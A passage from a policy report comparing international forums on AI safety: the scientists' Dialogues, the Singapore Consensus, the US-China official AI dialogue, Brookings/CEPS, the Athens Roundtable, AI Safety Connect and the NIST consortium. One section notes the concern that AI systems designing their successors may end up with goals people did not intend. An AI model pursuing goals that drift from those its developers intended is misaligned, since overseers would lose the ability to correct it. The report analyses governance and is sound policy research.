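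Guest and colleagues recommended the Chatham House Rule for what people said, but they were less sure about keeping the list of participants secret. Secrecy protects people whose careers could suffer if the public knew they had met a rival country's scientists, but a public list can make the event more credible. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of genetic engineering, thought that inviting journalists had made its recommendations more legitimate. One compromise is to publish some of the names. Guest and colleagues did not think organisers could or should hide the list from governments.

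They gave no fixed rule on turnover. Inviting new people adds contacts, but relationships grow stronger when the same people meet repeatedly. The Dialogues seem to have a stable core with changing guests, since Yao and Hinton attended both the Venice and Shanghai meetings. This makes it easier to return to earlier questions, but newer researchers may find it hard to get in.

In the guide, neutral funding means money from donors without strong ties to a political party or to a hard or soft line on a participating country. Guest and colleagues also suggested meeting in countries that have fairly good relations with both the United States and China, such as Singapore or Switzerland. Two of the first four Dialogues took place in China and none in the United States. These locations may have made it easier for senior Chinese scientists to attend, but they could give American critics an argument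 against the meetings.

The guide also covers three ways in which a dialogue could do harm:

- Participants might leave more excited about powerful AI, or more worried about losing a race to build it, than concerned about safety. Guest and colleagues advised chairs to keep to safety and avoid military uses.
- Scientists could lose influence at home if people accused them of helping an adversary or conducting foreign policy without permission. Inviting people from other countries might make the event look less like a private channel between two rivals.
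- Participants might reveal how to build more capable systems. This could speed up development and give dangerous knowledge to more people, and employers who feared it might keep their staff away. The suggested remedy is to ban technical specifics and discuss concepts instead.

The last remedy conflicts with the advice to build trust through technical work. Two scientists can discuss deception in general without revealing anything confidential, but checking a claim about a particular model may require details their employers want to protect. The Venice group's proposal on verification addresses this problem, because better methods could let one side check a claim without learning how the other built the model.

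### What Pugwash achieved

The main precedent in the guide is the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear arms control. Guest and colleagues wrote that international networks of experts seem to have helped countries cooperate on arms control. They cited two papers on AI governance for this, while the historians they cited elsewhere were more cautious.

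Pugwash participants found their national loyalties "impossible to relinquish", according to the historians Alison Kraft and Carola Sachse, whom Guest and colleagues quote. They describe the organisers' belief that scientists could set those loyalties aside, at least for a while, as a myth. The myth may still have helped to preserve goodwill when relations between the governments were bad. Soviet participants were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs, and Guest and colleagues expect much the same of Chinese scientists today.

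Pugwash struggled to gain acceptance in Washington. According to the historian Paul Rubinson, President Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided it, fearing that opponents would accuse officials of dealing with communist stooges. Pugwash also seems to have lost credibility because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans considered biased towards communism. Other groups stayed away because they found Pugwash too anti-communist. Neutral funding would have removed the concern about Eaton, but probably not the wider suspicion of people who talk to the other side.

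The strongest case for Pugwash's influence concerns missile defence. At a 1964 conference in India, American scientists argued that defences against nuclear missiles would speed up the arms race, because each country would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has argued that such contacts helped Soviet scientists persuade their leaders. But the Soviet premier rejected the argument in 1967. The two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, after more than two years of official negotiations, and by then both had other reasons to want one, including the cost of the defences.

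Pugwash probably helped to spread an idea that governments later used, but this took about eight years and also required official talks. AI scientists may not have that long. The Pugwash example is a better argument for starting unofficial talks early and continuing them than for expecting any one statement to change policy.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government organised its first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in April 2025 and its second in May 2026. Participants at each meeting agreed on research priorities, which the organisers published as the Singapore Consensus. The 2026 edition lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Singapore therefore has much broader access to company experts than the Dialogues, which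 bring together a small group of mostly senior academics.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, supplied four of the seven members of the 2026 secretariat. Two others came from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, and one came from the Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind the open letter on pausing AI training. Singapore therefore pays for at least part of the staff. As a small country that trades with both the United States and China, it is a more neutral sponsor than either of them. The Future of Life Institute is a campaigning organisation, so its place in the secretariat is harder to reconcile with neutrality, though a 14-member steering committee also oversees the work.

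In 2025 the organisers sent participants a draft and revised it after their comments. The draft drew on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by many governments. The contributors grouped research into three areas: assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after release. In 2026 they updated the text and added a fourth area, society's ability to withstand accidents and misuse, because efforts to prevent them had left gaps. They also wrote a companion report on AI agents, with ten principles such as giving an agent no more access than it needs. A new note for policymakers groups the research by subject, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and child safety.

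Broad agreement was easier because the contributors left out the most divisive subjects. They described their work as a scientific consensus, not a policy document, so it does not tell governments whether to license, restrict or ban a system. They also accepted that cooperation might not extend to sensitive intellectual property. A Chinese company and an American one can agree that better tests are needed without agreeing to let others test their models. A list can also satisfy more than 100 people by including something for each of them, which makes it less useful to an official who can fund only three projects.

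In the 2026 edition, the contributors wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods would not be enough unless developers had stronger reasons to use them. Creating those reasons is a matter for policy, which the contributors had excluded from their consensus on research. The Dialogues' statements are more useful on policy because their signatories said what governments should require.

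| Choice | International Dialogues | Singapore conference |
|---|---|---|
| Convener | The Safe AI Forum, with well-known scientists | Singapore's government |
| Members | A small core of senior scientists, with changing guests | More than 100 contributors from companies, universities, governments and non-profits |
| Funding | Charitable grants, some for only a year | Singapore pays for at least some of the staff |
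| Staff | A small non-profit | Officials and staff from two non-profits |
| Confidentiality | Private discussion, public statement | Named contributors, published report |
| Output | Agreed demands on governments and developers | Agreed research priorities |
| Follow-up | Later meetings return to earlier demands | A new edition after about a year |

The two groups overlap more than the table suggests. All four scientists who convened the Venice meeting (Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang) are on Singapore's steering committee for 2026, and so is Xue Lan. When both groups ask for better ways to verify safety claims, officials should not count this as two independent opinions. Officials or staff of public bodies in Britain, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and China contributed in 2026, but apparently nobody from the US government did. The government of the country with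 the most leading AI companies therefore seems to have had little part in the agreement.

### Have the statements influenced policy?

Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, has made the boldest claim for the Dialogues, saying that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a "critical and credible source of references" for their policies and regulations. He named no law or regulation that had done so. FAR.AI published the claim in its own post about the Venice meeting, which Zhang had helped to convene. He may well know of discussions that outsiders do not, but he is praising his own project and nobody else can check the claim.

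Zhang's account is plausible in China's case because of who attends the Dialogues. Xue Lan has chaired an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance, so he could pass on the Beijing statement's ideas directly. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety, which fits Zhang's account. But China had also taken part in the British government's summit in November 2023, and its regulators had been writing rules for AI before the Dialogues began, so it could have reached the same position without the scientists.

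More recent official language also resembles the statements. At a meeting with Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Nine days earlier, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Venice group had asked for safety checks before release and for incident reporting, and both are now on the official agenda. By 2026, however, companies, safety institutes and many other experts were asking for these measures too, and a series of serious incidents had given governments their own reasons to act.

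An official document that cited a statement, or adopted one of its less common ideas, would be better evidence of influence. One such idea is shutting unsafe developers out of a country's market, and neither government has announced a plan to do it. The Singapore Consensus's influence would be easier to check, because a researcher could compare what governments and foundations funded before and after each edition. For now, it is reasonable to believe the meetings helped some influential people in China take extreme risks seriously. There is no good public evidence that the statements shaped regulation in many countries.

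Chatham House argued in 2024 that meetings between scientists can make AI safety less political, and it cited the Beijing dialogue as an example of talks that continued despite rivalry. But it warned that policymakers can co-opt independent experts, reframe what they say or blame them. A minister may quote a Dialogue statement only because it supports something the government already wanted.

### The official dialogue between the United States and China

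Unofficial meetings matter most when governments are not talking, and the American and Chinese governments have resumed talks on AI. Their officials had discussed it in Geneva in May 2024, but that dialogue did not continue. They met again in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks and agreed to set up a channel for reporting major AI incidents, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN.

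Trump and Xi endorsed the plan at their summit in Washington later that month. The White House named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said it would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The dialogue has met once if the September talks count, and China counts them. UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next round. The round was still to come on 24 November, and Gilad Abiri proposed in a Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

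The governments have not fully explained what they have promised. Bessent's plans for November included testing methods, human control and the incident channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Shenzhen, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when they would apply. Bessent also said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks included this.

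Scientists could help with the practical details. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need its own rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

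An unofficial group could test such a threshold on real cases. For the Hugging Face break-in, it could ask American and Chinese scientists separately whether each government should have told the other, when, and in how much technical detail. If the scientists disagreed, officials would learn that their definition was unclear before they had to use it in an emergency. Scientists can also try several definitions and drop the bad ones, which may be hard for a government once it has proposed one. The scientists need enough contact with officials to know which definitions are under discussion, which is another reason to involve policy people earlier than the Venice organisers did.

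Unofficial groups can also discuss subjects that the governments avoid. Experts told VOA that they did not expect the official talks to cover technological cooperation or comprehensive rules for AI. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thought the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as current relations allow. The Dialogues can keep working on red lines and verification, to give governments a starting point if relations improve.

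The official channel is also vulnerable because it is tied to trade talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The leaders still met, but a worse dispute could stop both the trade talks and the AI dialogue. A scientists' meeting with its own funding does not depend on trade talks, though either government could still prevent its scientists from travelling.

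China has left room for such meetings. A foreign ministry spokesperson said in September that China was willing to talk to the United States through the official dialogue "and other channels", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He also called the United Nations the main channel for governing AI, so he was not specifically endorsing Track II. The official dialogue makes it harder for critics to call American scientists disloyal for having any contact with China. But a public statement that contradicts their government's position could now cause offence by looking like interference in a negotiation. The Safe AI Forum may sometimes do better to give officials a private paper first and publish the scientists' statement later.

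## Forums run by non-profit organisations: Brookings and CEPS, the Athens Roundtable, AI Safety Connect

The Safe AI Forum is one of several non-profits that host meetings on AI, and most of the others include serving officials. The Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence gathers officials from the same seven governments about four times a year, the Athens Roundtable brings together some 140 people annually, and AI Safety Connect holds large meetings every six months. Governments do not appoint or dismiss the people who run these forums, so an official who dislikes what a host does can only complain or stay away. A host that campaigns therefore risks driving officials away. AI Safety Connect took this risk in September 2026 when it asked governments to limit AI systems that improve themselves.

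### The Forum for Cooperation on AI

The Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a research institute in Brussels, started the forum in 2019. Brookings lists the seven governments as Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Senior officials from these governments meet experts from companies, universities and civil society. Cameron Kerry and Elham Tabassi of Brookings lead the forum with Andrea Renda, the director of research at CEPS.

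The forum held nine dialogues in its first 18 months, with hundreds of participants in all. It now holds four a year, and the 29th took place on 31 March 2026. For each recent dialogue, Brookings publishes the date, the title and a few lines on what the group discussed, but not who came or what any government said. This lets officials criticise another country's draft law without being quoted publicly. But outsiders cannot tell how senior the officials were or whether the same ones returned.

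A dialogue often combines a presentation with a discussion and covers two subjects. In May 2024 the forum's leaders presented a "recipe for global governance", which mapped the international bodies that already dealt with AI. They compared linking these bodies in a network with creating a new body to coordinate them. The group then discussed AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced systems. At another dialogue, in October 2023, participants ranked the areas where countries most needed to cooperate, which is a quick way to find out where governments agree before negotiations start. They also discussed which initiatives, if any, looked promising.

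Regular meetings also let the group follow a subject as it develops. In October 2023 it heard about the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for AI developers, and it returned to the subject a year later. In May 2025 it discussed how developers would report on what they were doing under the code. Twenty-five organisations in nine countries had submitted such reports by February 2026, according to Mathias Cormann, head of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

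The forum met four times a year but did not react quickly to generative AI. It discussed general-purpose AI on 7 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but did not hold its session on generative AI until the following May. AI safety has been an occasional subject, and two of the fifteen dialogues between October 2022 and March 2026 had AI safety institutes in their titles. Recent sessions dealt with national control over AI technology, the energy that data centres use, and why the economic gains from AI are so uneven. These subjects are reasonable for seven governments that want to cooperate on AI in general, but a forum on dangerous capabilities would need a narrower agenda.

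### What happened to the 15 recommendations

In October 2021 the forum published an interim report, *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, with 15 recommendations on aligning regulation, developing technical standards and running joint research projects. Kerry, Renda and two colleagues wrote it under their own names, which lets the forum's leaders give advice without committing the officials who attend. The Academies' forums, by contrast, may not make recommendations.

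Nadine Dorries, then the British minister for digital policy, called the report "excellent" when Brookings launched it, but this is weak evidence of the report's influence, since politeness would explain it equally well. In December 2022 the forum reviewed progress on the recommendations, which few of the bodies in earlier sections are known to have done. Brookings does not give the result of that review or claim, in its account of the forum, that any government adopted a recommendation.

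The seven governments have cooperated more since 2021. All of them joined the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The forum discussed the network days before that meeting, but governments had already decided to create it. Similarly, the forum heard about the Hiroshima process from people who knew what the G7 was doing. It seems to have helped officials keep up with each other's plans more than it gave them new ones.

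Government papers from before and after the dialogues could show whether the forum did more, as with the Clinical Research Roundtable and Medicare. But its main benefit may be that officials who later negotiate with each other have already met, which would not appear in any document.

### The Athens Roundtable

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, organises the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. The seventh edition took place in London on 4 December 2025, with the OECD and UNESCO as partners and an opening reception at the House of Lords. It had 140 participants, according to The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026). The speakers included officials from the European Commission, NATO and Britain's AI Security Institute, and a policy executive from Anthropic. Tabassi, who helps lead the Brookings forum, also spoke.

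Everyone attended panels in the morning. The afternoon had two closed sessions, one on AI risks that no country should accept and the other on preventing and preparing for serious incidents. This is a sensible way to use a single day, because everyone hears the same briefing before smaller groups work on a problem. Two months later, The Future Society published a report on the event, with a separate summary of each closed session.

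The participants discussed red lines for five groups of risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- lethal autonomous weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- AI control of critical infrastructure
- large-scale manipulation and psychological exploitation

They also talked about common rules for reporting incidents, secure ways to share information and early warnings. The most useful idea, which connected the two sessions, was that incident reports could show when AI systems were getting close to a red line, and an unexpected incident could show that governments needed to draw another one. The Beijing red lines lacked such a procedure. But somebody would have to read incident reports all year, which an annual event cannot do without staff who keep working between editions.

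The Future Society says openly that months of policy research, advocacy and coalition-building informed the 2025 agenda. Three months before the London meeting, it helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a petition for governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026. In its highlights from the Roundtable, The Future Society lists red lines first among the areas where it says cooperation is in everyone's interest, and it reports no objections. The participants may have agreed, but an official who was not there cannot tell whether the idea came from them or from the host.

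### AI Safety Connect

Two co-founders of The Future Society, Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, started AI Safety Connect in early 2025. It meets alongside the UN General Assembly and the AI summits, which governments host. Miailhe said in New Delhi that discussions of safety needed "a faster tempo", with a global meeting every six months. The first meeting was in Paris in February 2025, followed by New York that September, New Delhi in February 2026 and New York again on 25 September 2026. The next is due in Switzerland in 2027.

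Ministers are already in town for the larger event, so a small organisation can attract guests who wouldn't make a special trip. LatestLY's *AI Safety Connect Convenes 250 Global Leaders in New Delhi* (2026) describes a day with nine panels, workshops and demonstrations of safety tools. Speakers included the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, and the director of the European AI Office. Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Amazon Web Services sent people to discuss companies' safety work.

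Guests like these have little time. Two days later, AI Safety Connect held a one-hour panel for ministers and heads of international organisations. The hour included introductions, so the five panellists had less than twelve minutes each on average.

On a one-hour panel, Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, explained what policymakers need from researchers. She had once worked on expanding Singapore's airport, where the largest jets disturb the air so much that the next aircraft must wait longer before taking off. A longer wait is safer but allows fewer flights, and the people who set it rely on research, tests and simulations. She wanted similar evidence for AI, showing which safety measures work and what a country gives up by adopting them. The panelists could not provide that evidence in an hour, but the discussion could give researchers a better question to work on.

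AI Safety Connect also runs small workshops. Its *AI Safety Frontier Lab Coordination Workshop* (2025) advertised a two-hour session in New York for at most ten people, including safety researchers from leading AI companies. The Chatham House Rule applied, and participants did not represent their employers. The first half was about how companies could coordinate on safety, and the second was about how to define red lines and check whether a system had crossed one. The organisers planned the session as a trial for a series in 2026. In New Delhi they held closed discussions with senior people from industry, and Miailhe said they would publish the results.

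Some guests return. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, spoke at both New York meetings. Teo took part in New York in 2025 and in New Delhi five months later. Nobody has a fixed seat, though, so AI Safety Connect is somewhere between a conference series and a standing forum.

AI Safety Connect also involves countries that are not in the Brookings forum. Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* lists speakers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese cloud company UCloud at the 2025 meeting. A year later Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, argued that countries that use AI should help set safety requirements, even if they do not develop it. The Brookings forum has held sessions about Africa and Latin America, but none of its seven governments is from either region.

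The September 2026 meeting had about 300 invited guests, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), a Manila Times report. One subject was what happens when a company notices a problem it does not yet understand. An early warning could help other companies with the same weakness but expose the first company to lawsuits if the details turn out to be wrong. Participants discussed "safe harbour" rules that would reduce this legal risk. The subject suits a mixed group because companies know what stops them from reporting and officials know which laws they could change.

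### Who pays for them

Brookings does not name the forum's funders in its description of the project. It has disclosed in articles on technology that it receives general, unrestricted support from companies including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. This money is not earmarked for the forum, and no public evidence shows that donors influenced its agenda. But these companies have a direct interest in how seven governments regulate AI, and they support the institution whose staff choose the forum's subjects. Brookings could address this by listing its relevant donors beside the record of each dialogue.

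The Future Society names partners for the 2025 Roundtable but no funders. Some of its own money comes from philanthropy. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises wealthy donors on grants, recommended up to $469,000 for The Future Society's general support. The donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The Future Society can spend general support on staff between events.

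AI Safety Connect thanked four supporters of its New Delhi meeting, none of them an AI company: the Minderoo Foundation, the investment firm Sympatico Ventures, the Future of Life Institute and a fund called AISTOF. People connected with three of them had prominent roles that week. Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, gave an opening address calling for regulation. Eileen Donahoe, the founder of Sympatico Ventures, chaired the panel with the ministers. Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, sat on that panel and called for AI development to slow down.

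Sponsors of the Academies' drug forum got seats in much the same way. Philanthropists usually have less to gain financially from a policy than drug companies do, but they can want a particular result just as much. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, so a slowdown could cost him money. That makes his support for one more convincing, but participants should still know about both interests.

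### The CNAS AI Governance Forum

Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, chairs the AI Governance Forum at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington that specialises in defence. CNAS lists 25 other members. Six work for Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Anthropic, and others come from consultancies, universities and research groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Future of Life Institute also has a member.

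The chair can introduce bills and question officials, so he can bring the group's research directly into Congress. The forum also gives six large companies repeated access to a legislator who votes on their regulation. His seat is up for election every two years, and the Senate's AI Insight Forums showed how much a series can depend on one politician's position. A co-chair from the other party would help with both problems. CNAS lists no funders, meeting dates or publications on the forum's page, so outsiders have little evidence by which to judge its work.

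| Choice | Forum for Cooperation on AI | Athens Roundtable | AI Safety Connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | Brookings and CEPS | The Future Society, with the OECD and UNESCO | Its two founders, with partner organisations |
| Members | Officials from seven governments, plus experts | 140 participants in 2025 | 250 in New Delhi, about 300 invited in September 2026; some return |
| Funding | Forum's funders not named; AI companies have supported Brookings | Event's funders not named; host receives charitable grants | Foundations, a non-profit and an investment firm |
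| Staff | Three leaders from two research institutes | The Future Society's staff | Its own team, helped by co-hosts |
| Confidentiality | Subjects public, participants not named | Panels, then closed sessions | Reported panels; some closed workshops |
| Output | Reports by named authors | A report and two session summaries | Public statements; some workshop results promised |
| Follow-up | Next dialogue in about three months | Next edition in about a year | Next meeting in about six months |

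### AI Safety Connect's statement on recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems design and train their successors with less and less human help. Katarina Slama, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections* that as AI takes over more of this process, people find it harder to make sure the next system has the goals they intended.

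On 24 September 2026, the day before its New York meeting, AI Safety Connect published the *Statement on RSI 2026* with The Future Society and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation. The three organisations asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until it can be done safely. Companies currently set their own limits and judge whether they have kept to them. The organisations wanted governments to use those limits to establish a common threshold that an independent party could check.

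They also made three more general demands:

- An independent authority should have the power to enforce regulation. Developers would have to show it that their most capable systems are safe, including systems they use only inside the company.
- Auditors should decide what to test and be free to publish what they find.
- Companies should investigate serious incidents and report them quickly and publicly, while governments prepare an international response that includes ways to shut systems down.

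More than 27 heads of state and government had signed a call that week to keep AI under human control. The call, led by Norway and Finland, asked for mandatory testing, shared incident reports and work towards international verification. AI Safety Connect and its partners welcomed it in their statement and asked the leaders to go further. Four days later, Brakel (2026) responded to the leaders on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*, which called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. The Institute had also signed AI Safety Connect's statement.

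#### The case for taking a position

Miailhe told the New York meeting that it was time to stop "admiring the problem" and act. This is a fair criticism of many forums, where officials can hear every side of a question for years without anyone telling them what to do. The statement gave them something specific to accept or reject, and it came out the week leaders were deciding whether to join the Norwegian and Finnish initiative.

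Urgency strengthens this argument. Its proponents believe that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond and that self-improving systems would widen the gap. If they are right, a host that waits for all its guests to agree could act too late for a limit to be possible. While the host stays silent, the companies also go on setting the limits themselves.

Openness is another advantage. Miailhe, Hodes and their funders had strong views before they published anything, and officials are better off knowing those views, because a host that keeps its opinions private can still choose speakers who share them.

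#### The case against

A campaign can narrow the range of opinions at a forum. At the 2025 meeting in New York, the discussion of red lines involved Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and the heads of two teams behind the petition, Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA. Iliadis asked whether red lines would stop innovation, and Aguirre, who supported them, answered. In the published account, nobody argued that they would. In New Delhi, officials from Denmark, Brazil, Japan and Singapore joined a workshop that built on the petition, according to AI Safety Connect's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). The workshop looked for areas where countries already agreed. This is useful, but an official who doubted the whole approach would have had to challenge the workshop's starting point.

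Private workshops create a more serious difficulty because their hosts can also be campaigning to restrict the companies whose researchers attend. CeSIA helped to organise the October 2025 workshop for company researchers and then helped to write the statement on self-improvement. If a researcher admitted at such a workshop that her company's tests were weak, the Chatham House Rule would allow the hosts to use that information in their next campaign. Nothing suggests that CeSIA or AI Safety Connect did this, but the possibility could make a cautious researcher say less or make her employer stop her from attending.

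The US government is the hardest participant to replace, because so many leading AI companies are American. The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that Donald Trump told the General Assembly that week that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the UN should focus on sharing good practice. American officials who hold these views could have attended a neutral discussion of incident reporting, but they will find it harder to attend a forum whose host has called for an international authority to police AI developers.

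#### What the evidence suggests so far

Crampton and Michael Sellitto of Anthropic both still spoke the day after the statement came out, as did officials from Finland, Canada, Kenya and the UN Development Programme, but they had presumably accepted their invitations before they saw it. Reports of the meeting mention a California state senator but no US federal officials, which probably had more to do with Trump's policy than with the statement.

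The red-lines petition is a better test, because more time has passed. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) announced that its organisers would present the petition at AI Safety Connect's first meeting in New York. Microsoft, Google DeepMind and officials from several countries still came to New Delhi five months later, so supporting a cause does not automatically drive companies or governments away.

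The 2025 petition was easier for AI companies to accept. It asked governments to agree on red lines by a later date, while the 2026 statement asks them to restrict how companies build their next systems. The petition had more than 200 signatories, including senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed the 2026 statement, but no leading AI company had. A few days earlier, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation, but that request did not commit them to the limit in the statement.

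The 22 signatories are also less independent of each other than they appear. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants from Tallinn to The Future Society and CeSIA in 2026, and the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, supported AI Safety Connect's New Delhi meeting. All three organisations that wrote the statement therefore have some financial connection to him. So does FAR.AI, which signed it and had helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Donors naturally support people they agree with, and there is no sign that Tallinn asked for the statement. An official should still count the signatories as one network with a shared view, at least until organisations from outside it sign.

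On balance, AI Safety Connect would have done better to leave the statement to its partners. The Future Society and CeSIA were already known for campaigning, and the demands would have been the same without a third author. AI Safety Connect had more to lose, because its value depends on bringing together people who disagree. It could have given the other two a place on the programme and invited someone from a company or the US government to reply. It could also have followed the Brookings forum, where named people publish recommendations that the forum itself does not adopt.

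No government has said that AI Safety Connect's signature persuaded it to support a limit it would otherwise have ignored. The argument for signing would be stronger if one had been persuaded in this way. The 2027 meeting in Switzerland will give a better idea of the drawbacks of signing, especially if company researchers who attended earlier private workshops decline to return.

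## Forums run by government agencies: the NIST consortium and the network of AI safety institutes

Government agencies already employ officials and can hire researchers, whereas non-profit hosts have to persuade officials to come to their meetings. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought more than 200 organisations into a consortium on AI safety, and ten governments linked their AI safety institutes in an international network. Both groups have since dropped the word "safety" from their names.

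### Researchers on the government's staff

Britain, the United States and Japan set up the first AI safety institutes in 2023 and 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that all three were technical bodies with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers. Their main work was evaluation, or testing what an AI system can do in areas such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The British institute had dozens of researchers and about £100 million to last until 2030, while the American one had about a dozen staff and $10 million.

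In-house researchers can get findings to policymakers months sooner than a university team, which usually writes a paper, waits for reviewers and hopes that a civil servant notices the result. Institute staff can brief a colleague as soon as they trust a finding, and they can include details that would be dangerous to publish. They may also know which decisions are coming up. France's institute advises evaluators who are short of time or money to start by asking which decision a test will inform, who will make it and what result would change the next step, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute, UK AISI. In-house researchers can ask the decision-maker these questions directly.

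The American institute has contacts across the government. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies among the bodies it should work with. It should also cooperate regularly with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of advanced chips.

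### How the NIST consortium began

The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute's dozen people could not cover the whole field, so in November 2023 NIST published a call for members, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023). The agency wanted "a convening space" where members could share knowledge, and planned joint research projects and prototype tests. It said it needed better ways to evaluate AI systems before organisations could properly apply its existing guidance on AI risk.

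An applicant had to send NIST a letter describing its expertise, the role it wanted and any data, models or products it would bring. NIST chose members from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. Membership was therefore open to many kinds of organisation, but it did not mean that NIST considered a member among the best in its field.

Each member then signed a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, a contract that federal laboratories use for joint research with outside organisations. By law, the laboratory can share staff and equipment with a partner under such an agreement but cannot pay it. NIST mentioned no fee in its call for members but asked for contributions in kind, such as expert staff, AI models, data, technical infrastructure, or space for workshops and visiting researchers. Amazon, a member, can lend an engineer for a day a week much more easily than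 a small charity can.

NIST (2023) first asked for letters of interest by 2 December, but it kept accepting them until mid-January and received over 600, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). The consortium started in February 2024 with more than 200 members and had more than 290 by the end of the year.

AI safety researchers joined the consortium from the start. NIST's collection of members' statements includes one from Elizabeth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. She said she was "very excited" to help develop evaluation as a science. Apollo Research, which also evaluates advanced systems, and the Center for AI Safety contributed statements too, as did BP and a company that provides mental health care for children. NIST's member list also includes Boeing, the tractor maker Deere and a seed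 company.

Members such as hospitals and banks can explain how AI fails in everyday use, which a safety researcher may never see. But few members could judge whether a new model would help somebody make a biological weapon. The consortium needed smaller working groups because 290 organisations could not usefully discuss such a question together.

### What the members produced

In its first year the consortium worked on five subjects: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content such as fake images, evaluations, the security of models, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Members met in person for the first time in December 2024 at the University of Maryland. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, they presented three main pieces of work:

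- findings on a template that organisations could use to report voluntarily how they manage the risks of generative AI
- ideas for measuring whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology
- an assessment of how well companies can protect models from deliberate misuse, and what to do next.

All three subjects were relevant to decisions facing companies or agencies. But NIST did not say that any agency had changed a rule or practice because of this work, and ten months was probably too soon to expect such a change. The institute also had only about one employee for every 24 consortium members, although scientists elsewhere in NIST helped.

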